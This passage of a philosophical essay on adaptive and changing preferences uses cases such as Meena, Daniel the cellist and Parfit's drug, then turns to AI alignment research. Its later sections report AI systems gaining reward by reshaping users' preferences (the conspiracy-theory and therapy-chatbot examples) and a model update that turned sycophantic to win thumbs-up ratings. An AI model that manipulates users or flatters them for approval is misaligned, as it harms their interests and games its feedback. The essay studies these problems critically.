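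This is a good objection to relying only on how a preference formed. But Meena, who learned from childhood what a good wife does, may think carefully about eating last and still endorse it. Bruckner acknowledges that he needs a fuller account of reflection. If any reflection is enough, people can endorse clearly irrational preferences, but if they must first know everything about the alternatives, his account faces the same problems as appeals to fully informed selves. Bruckner also resists the objection that a person who keeps her hopes very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life. Here he disagrees with Sen about welfare itself, since Sen thinks Meena's diet is no less harmful to her because she approves of it.

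Disability raises a similar dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* explains that the assumption that disabled people are badly off because of their disabilities has influenced decisions about abortion, life-saving treatment for infants and priorities in health care. Many disabled people disagree. Others sometimes reply that these people have merely adapted to their condition, and treat greater reported contentment as a sign of more thorough adaptation.

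Elizabeth Barnes objects to this answer, notably in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). She holds that physical and sensory disabilities do not by themselves make people worse off overall, and blames much of the harm on how society treats disabled people. Nobody dismisses a contented woman's account of her life as adaptation just because men have more options. A critic who dismisses a contented deaf person's account has to assume that deafness is bad, which is what the two disagree about. This argument works against anyone who uses adaptation as evidence that disability is bad, but it does not show that disability is neutral, since a critic might have other evidence.

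Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, reaches a more limited conclusion. Some philosophers think adaptive preferences are a problem because they are not autonomous, and others because they are bad for the people who have them. He argues that neither view justifies a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their own lives. That seems right, because even if a disabled person is mistaken about one part of her life, her disability is not a reason to doubt everything else she reports.

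### How people with serious disabilities rate their lives

Disabled people often rate their lives more highly than others expect. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Among those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and often communicate by moving their eyes. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. But the researchers had invited 168 people, and those who did not take part may have been less happy.

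These surveys do not show how much becoming disabled changes a person's welfare. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Richard Lucas, 2007) used German and British surveys that questioned the same people year after year. After people became disabled, their reported welfare fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over time. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee also used British data, and estimated that people regained about 30% of the life satisfaction they had lost after a severe disability and 50% after a moderate one.

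Many people with serious disabilities think their lives are good, but people who become disabled usually report a lasting fall in satisfaction. This makes it harder to believe that disabled people simply talk themselves into contentment. Barnes could reply that the fall may reflect lost jobs, inaccessible buildings and other people's prejudice. Researchers could test this by comparing people with the same condition in places with better and worse support. They could also study people disabled from birth, who have no earlier life to miss.

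### Asking people whose options have widened

People who have lived both with and without a restriction seem to be the best judges of whether it was bad for them, but Elster points out that their preferences may only reflect what they are now used to. If a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may have adapted to it as he once adapted to the countryside. Elster suggests considering whether he would still prefer the city after moving back. He should if he has learned something, but he will probably come to prefer the countryside again if he has only got used to the city. Elster notes that the test is imperfect, because a preference can also be hard to reverse when it comes from addiction rather than learning.

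In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a colostomy, in which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Former patients whose colostomies had been reversed were willing to give up more than people who still had one. The current patients may have adapted and no longer seen how bad their condition was, or the former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so an optimiser that relied on experience would still have to decide which group's answers to use.

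Nussbaum's villagers raise a similar question, since a programme that encourages women to complain may teach them which complaints to make as well as what they lack. A researcher could follow women like Meena who gain an income and later lose it, for example when a factory closes. If they still thought the old division of food unfair after losing their wages, they would seem to have learned something. If they went back to thinking it proper, their views would probably depend on their situation. Studying former nuns would reveal less about Agnes, because those who leave an order are mostly those it did not suit.

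Such evidence could resolve much of the disagreement among people who think welfare is getting what one really wants. They would have good reason to discount Meena's present preference if nearly every woman who gained an income asked for an equal share of the food, and kept asking after losing the income. They would have to take her preference much more seriously if most of the women continued to eat last.

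Neither result would settle their disagreement with Sen, who thinks it is bad for Meena to be underfed whatever she would choose. He can also accept that she might eat last out of commitment, like the daughter who gives up her career, and still be worse off for it.

An optimiser can often help Meena without resolving this. If it provides enough food for the whole household, she can eat properly without taking anything from her sons. If she then eats properly, she probably never valued going hungry for its own sake. If she still eats too little, someone should ask her why before deciding that she doesn't know what is good for her.

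## What happens when optimising changes what people want

If Meena's household always had enough food, she might come to want a full plate, and most people would welcome that change. But help can also change what people want in ways they would have objected to beforehand. An optimiser whose target depends on people's preferences has to decide which preferences to use, and its actions partly determine what people will later prefer.

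Suppose a bank offers a job to Daniel, who plays the cello in a small orchestra. He rates his life as a musician at 6 out of 10 and life as a banker at 4. But the job would change him, and after a few years he would rate banking at 9 and music at 3.

| | Life as a musician | Life as a banker |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's ratings if he stays in music | 6 | 4 |
| Daniel's ratings if he joins the bank | 3 | 9 |

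Whichever life he chose, he would think it was the better one.

### Which preferences should decide

An optimiser could judge Daniel's two lives by at least four standards. The table's scores for the last standard are invented, and are based on a list of goods that gives a lot of weight to artistic achievement.

| Standard | Musician | Banker | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's present preferences | 6 | 4 | Musician |
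| The preferences of the Daniel who would live each life | 6 | 9 | Banker |
| An equal mixture of the first two | 6 | 6.5 | Banker |
| A fixed list of goods | 7 | 5 | Musician |

Applying the first standard respects the person who has to make the decision, but it counts forty years that Daniel would rate at 9 as worth only 4. The result also depends on when someone applies the standard. An adviser who met Daniel ten years into his career at the bank would use his ratings from that time and conclude that banking was the better life.

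Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, raises a further problem for relying on a person's actual preferences. Like Parfit with his party and *King Lear*, Daniel would be glad of whichever life he chose, so which life was right to choose would depend on which he chose. He would have to predict his choice before he could work out whether it was right, which would leave him nothing to decide.

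Telling him to choose a life he will be glad of afterwards does not help, because he would be glad of either one. Bykvist's unmarried person could not follow the same advice, because he would wish to be single if he married and married if he stayed single.

Bykvist defends the second standard, which judges each possible life only by how the person would feel about it if they lived it. He thinks that how Daniel would feel about banking if he never became a banker is irrelevant to how good a banker's life would be for him. Bykvist gives the example of someone who would rate both of two lives at −20 if she lived the first, and both at 20 if she lived the second. She would never prefer one to the other, but the second is clearly better for her, because she would love it and detest the first.

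This is a convincing argument for paying attention to the person who would live the life. But it requires comparing the banker's 9 with the musician's 6, and the banker might simply be more generous with his ratings. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

The third standard gives some weight to both selves. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a version of this in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where a person making a decision takes a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. If Daniel's present self gets a weight of w and the self who would live each life gets the rest, banking scores

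4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Music scores 6 whatever the weights, so banking is better if w is below 60% and worse if above. Daniel's ratings don't determine what w should be, but his choice depends on it, just as Ruth's depended on the weight she gave to knowledge.

Counting every self Daniel could become avoids having to choose between them, but it can make the ranking of two lives depend on a third that he may have no intention of living. Adding up the columns of the first table gives 9 for music and 13 for banking. If he could also enter a monastery, where he would come to rate music at 10 and banking at 2, the totals would become 19 and 15, and music would rank above banking. Bykvist uses a similar case to argue that the attitudes he would have in such a third life should not count.

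The fixed list is the most stable of the four because changes in Daniel's preferences cannot alter it. But an optimiser using it would recommend music even if he came to dread every rehearsal. A list theorist could avoid this by adding enjoyment to the list, but then an optimiser could raise Daniel's score by changing what he enjoys.

Another approach is to tell Daniel how the bank would change him and see whether he still prefers music. Bykvist thinks this works for preferences that people hold only on the condition that they will still have them later. Someone who wants to be married only if he will still want it later may lose interest when he learns that he won't. But people do not hold their ideals on this condition. A person who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if he will have become a contented liar by then. Daniel might change his mind if he plays the cello because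 he enjoys it, but if he thinks music is what his life is for, he may only conclude that the bank is dangerous.

### When both selves agree

A choice that changes someone's preferences can cause trouble even when she would consider the same life better whichever option she chose. Suppose Elena can stay in her village or emigrate. If she stayed, she would feel neutral about her life there and dislike the idea of living abroad. If she emigrated, she would like her new life but think she would have liked the village even more.

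| | Life in the village | Life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Elena's ratings if she stays | 0 | −2 |
| Elena's ratings if she emigrates | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist shows that two attractive principles contradict each other in a case like this:

1. A life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while living it.
2. So life abroad would be good for Elena, and life in the village would not.
3. So the village cannot be better for her than life abroad.
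4. If someone would prefer one life to another whichever of them she lived, the first is better for her.
5. Elena would prefer the village whichever life she lived, so the village is better for her.

Bykvist gives up the principle in step 4. This seems right for Elena, who would be living a life she liked instead of one she felt indifferent to. But it is a difficult result for economists, who usually work with comparisons and might have expected their safest guide to be a preference that a person would hold whichever option they chose.

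The same principle can also send an optimiser round in circles. Suppose someone can live in Lima, Oslo or Rome, and that where she lives affects how she ranks them:

- In Lima she would rank Rome first, then Lima, then Oslo.
- In Oslo she would rank Lima first, then Oslo, then Rome.
- In Rome she would rank Oslo first, then Rome, then Lima.

Her ranking in each city is consistent. But she would prefer Lima to Oslo whichever of the two she lived in, and likewise Oslo to Rome and Rome to Lima. An optimiser that moved her whenever her present self and the self she would become agreed would take her endlessly from Oslo to Lima, then to Rome, then back to Oslo. Bykvist's own standard avoids this because it gives each life a single score, from the person who would live it.

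### Desires created in order to satisfy them

That standard still seems to reward an optimiser for making people easy to please. In a well-known example, Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You would always have a free supply, and the rest of your life would go on as before.

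If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the drug makes your life better, because a desire of strength 10, satisfied every morning, would add 3,650 units a year. Yet most people would refuse the offer, and few would feel they had missed out.

Parfit concludes that a preference theory should count only global preferences, which are about someone's life as a whole or a large part of it. Even if the addict's life contains more satisfied desires, most people would prefer a whole life without the addiction. Counting only global preferences explains why the injections are worthless, and is a good reason for an optimiser not to count every craving it could create and satisfy.

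Parfit's restriction to preferences about whole lives does not make the target stable, because those preferences can change too. Daniel and Elena are already rating whole lives. A stronger drug might make the addict think that a life of daily injections was the best anyone could have, and the restriction would not exclude that preference once she had it.

Bykvist could exclude the drug, because he assumes that all the preferences he considers are rational, autonomous and authentic, and he acknowledges that his theory does not deal with creating new desires and satisfying them. But excluding the drug without excluding the bank requires some way to distinguish them, since both would change what a person wants through a process she does not fully control. The bank would at least change Daniel by giving him experience of the work he came to value, whereas the drug would give the addict no reason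 to value the injections. This difference seems important, but a rating out of 10 does not record why a person wants something.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. A common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to how much pupils have learned until a school starts drilling pupils on past papers to raise its results.

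A measure based on people's choices can also fail when someone raises it by changing what people want. Suppose a cafeteria director earns a bonus for each customer who gets the lunch they most want, but she can cook only one dish a day. Of her 100 customers, 60 want fish and 40 want noodles, so serving fish earns her 60 bonuses. If she advertises noodles until 95 customers want them, serving noodles earns her 95. Her score rises by more than half, although the food is no better.

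Even if the director knew exactly what every customer wanted each day, she could still do better by changing what they wanted. This differs from the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, where an observer may misread people's preferences because choices alone do not reveal them.

One could give the director no credit for satisfying preferences she created. This would remove her reason to advertise, but it would also deny credit to a cookery teacher whose pupils came to love food they had never tried before. Treating the two differently requires a way to tell which changes leave people better off, and the optimiser was relying on people's preferences for that.

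### Machines that influence the people they serve

Researchers have found the same incentive in AI systems that learn from their users. Designers often train such systems to maximise a reward function, which scores each outcome. They usually assume that one fixed function represents what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the person's state of mind at time t, θ_t, determines how he would score each action. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

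In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would score being shown one at −100. If he sees it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who would score the next one at 100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them:

U = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here a_t is what the system does, and s_t and s_t+1 are the situations before and after. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps scores

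−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The total is positive whenever H is more than 2. Over ten steps the system gains 800 by turning Bob into someone he did not want to become. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained over many steps have a similar incentive, because each step's reward is usually a click or some other sign of what interests the user at that moment.

A designer could use Bob's initial preferences instead. The system would then leave him alone, which seems right. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still approves of unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have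 come to question them.

They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system could give a child cello lessons, which she would score at −100 now and 100 once she could play. Many people would think it should give her the lessons. So an optimiser can't tell good influence from bad by looking only at how much people approve before and after.

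Shortening the period over which the system adds up its rewards can help. If that period were a single step, the system would have no time to make up the reward it loses by influencing Bob. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter period can create other incentives to influence people. They also compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

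These small invented models show that a system could gain by changing people, but not how often real systems do so. The failure of eight objectives also does not prove that another would fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of how to weigh past and future selves.

### When users approve of flattery

An AI system can also win approval without changing what anyone wants. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had become too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt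 the model's behaviour was slightly off, but trials suggested that users liked it.

Those trials could hardly have detected the problem, because they relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. To find out whether the advice was good, a company would have needed other evidence, such as whether users who followed it were later glad they had.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether flattery affects more than users' approval of a model. In two experiments, 1,604 participants used either a flattering model or a less flattering one to think through disputes with other people, including real disputes from their own lives. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers more highly and were more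 willing to use it again.

The experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they do not show whose lives went worse. Some participants may also have been right about their disputes. But the experiments are good evidence that a system could receive higher ratings for advice that made a quarrel harder to mend.

Flattery is often an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, note that users may prefer flattery to truth, which can conflict with their own ultimate goals. A writer who wants to improve may still give a chatbot a thumbs-up for praising a weak chapter. An adviser could appeal to her stated goal and tell her the truth. But if months of praise led her to stop caring about improvement and want only encouragement, her rating would match her goal, and an optimiser that used her latest preferences would detect no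 problem.

### Looking for something steadier than preferences

Some AI researchers think this is a reason to stop using preferences as the target. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on making AI systems act according to human values. They judged that 87% used some form of utility maximisation and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. They also reported that 53% treated values as static, but that figure is unreliable because readers of the same paper agreed on this question only 51% of the time. The sample probably exaggerates how much the whole field relies on preferences, because it came from papers that cited four influential ones, three of which were about training AI on human preferences or feedback.

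Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on psychology and anthropology for a richer account of what people value. Their proposal could lead to a better target for optimisation, but it does not yet provide one.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing so. It proposes "thick models of value", which record why people want things as well as how they rank them. One method it describes treats values as the considerations people attend to when making a meaningful choice, excluding those that are only a means to something else. For example, a user who asks for help with healthy living might care about having energy and enjoying exercise, but not about her test results.

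Such a model could distinguish a change a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value may improve on another by correcting an error in it or filling a gap. Daniel would have learned something if he came to value banking because he discovered that he liked helping families buy homes. But if he lost interest in music only because he was too tired to play, an adviser could treat this as a loss, even if he no longer minded.

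This is probably the most promising way to keep a stable target because, unlike ratings, it takes account of the difference between the bank and the drug. It works best when a person has nothing to say in favour of the change, as with compulsive scrolling. It is less helpful when both selves can give reasons. Daniel the banker might say he used to be naive about money, while Daniel the musician would say the banker had forgotten what mattered.

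The evidence for thick models is also limited, and Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical. They report a study that asked Americans for the values behind their views on difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow, and 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. This suggests that people can accept a shared list of values that does not put their own first. It does not show that the list would stay the same after an AI system had acted on it. Edelman and colleagues also ask how anyone could reliably tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation.

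Laukkonen and colleagues would give the user more control. They use "positive alignment" to mean building AI that actively supports human flourishing, with users deciding what that involves. A user could ask a system to hold her to her long-term goals, and it would then guide her with her consent. They draw on pleasure, desires, objective goods and virtue, and do not want AI to treat well-being as a single objective to maximise.

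Consent makes such guidance much easier to defend, but it does not settle which decision should count when a person consents to different things at different times. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. The assistant could guard against a passing craving by waiting a day before accepting a change to her long-term goals. But a delay would not resolve the conflict if Alice had calmly changed her mind, or if the assistant had spent the previous month persuading her that her health did not matter.

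*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and rejects the aim of satisfying a person's preferences as far as possible. It argues that preferences change, depend on context and come from people's reasons and values, so they cannot be the target for an assistant that helps with every part of life. It proposes that such an assistant follow standards that suit its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

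A careers adviser who followed such a standard might describe both jobs to Daniel honestly, tell him that people who join the bank usually come to like it, and put no pressure on him. She would not have to decide which life was better. If he later came to love banking, that would not change whether she had advised him well. Her standard is therefore more stable than any target based on his preferences, but she has stopped trying to optimise his welfare. The people who negotiate the standard still need some idea of what is good for him, or they could not explain why she should mention that bankers are usually content.

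An adviser who does keep a target may not need to get every detail of it right. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that picks a few options from which a person makes the final choice. In one example, Alice chooses between three routes. Shown all three, she picks the best 90% of the time and the second-best otherwise. An assistant that wrongly ranks the worst route second shows her only the best and the worst, so she always picks the best. The paper proves more generally that an assistant is more useful to a person when it disagrees with her about the options she values least, and less useful when it disagrees about her favourite.

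This result is reassuring for an optimiser with imperfect knowledge of people. But it assumes that Alice has a true ranking that stays the same however often she uses the assistant. Daniel's adviser could safely be wrong about which of the jobs he would never enjoy is the worst, but she needs to be right about his favourite, which depends on whether she asks him before or after his preferences change.
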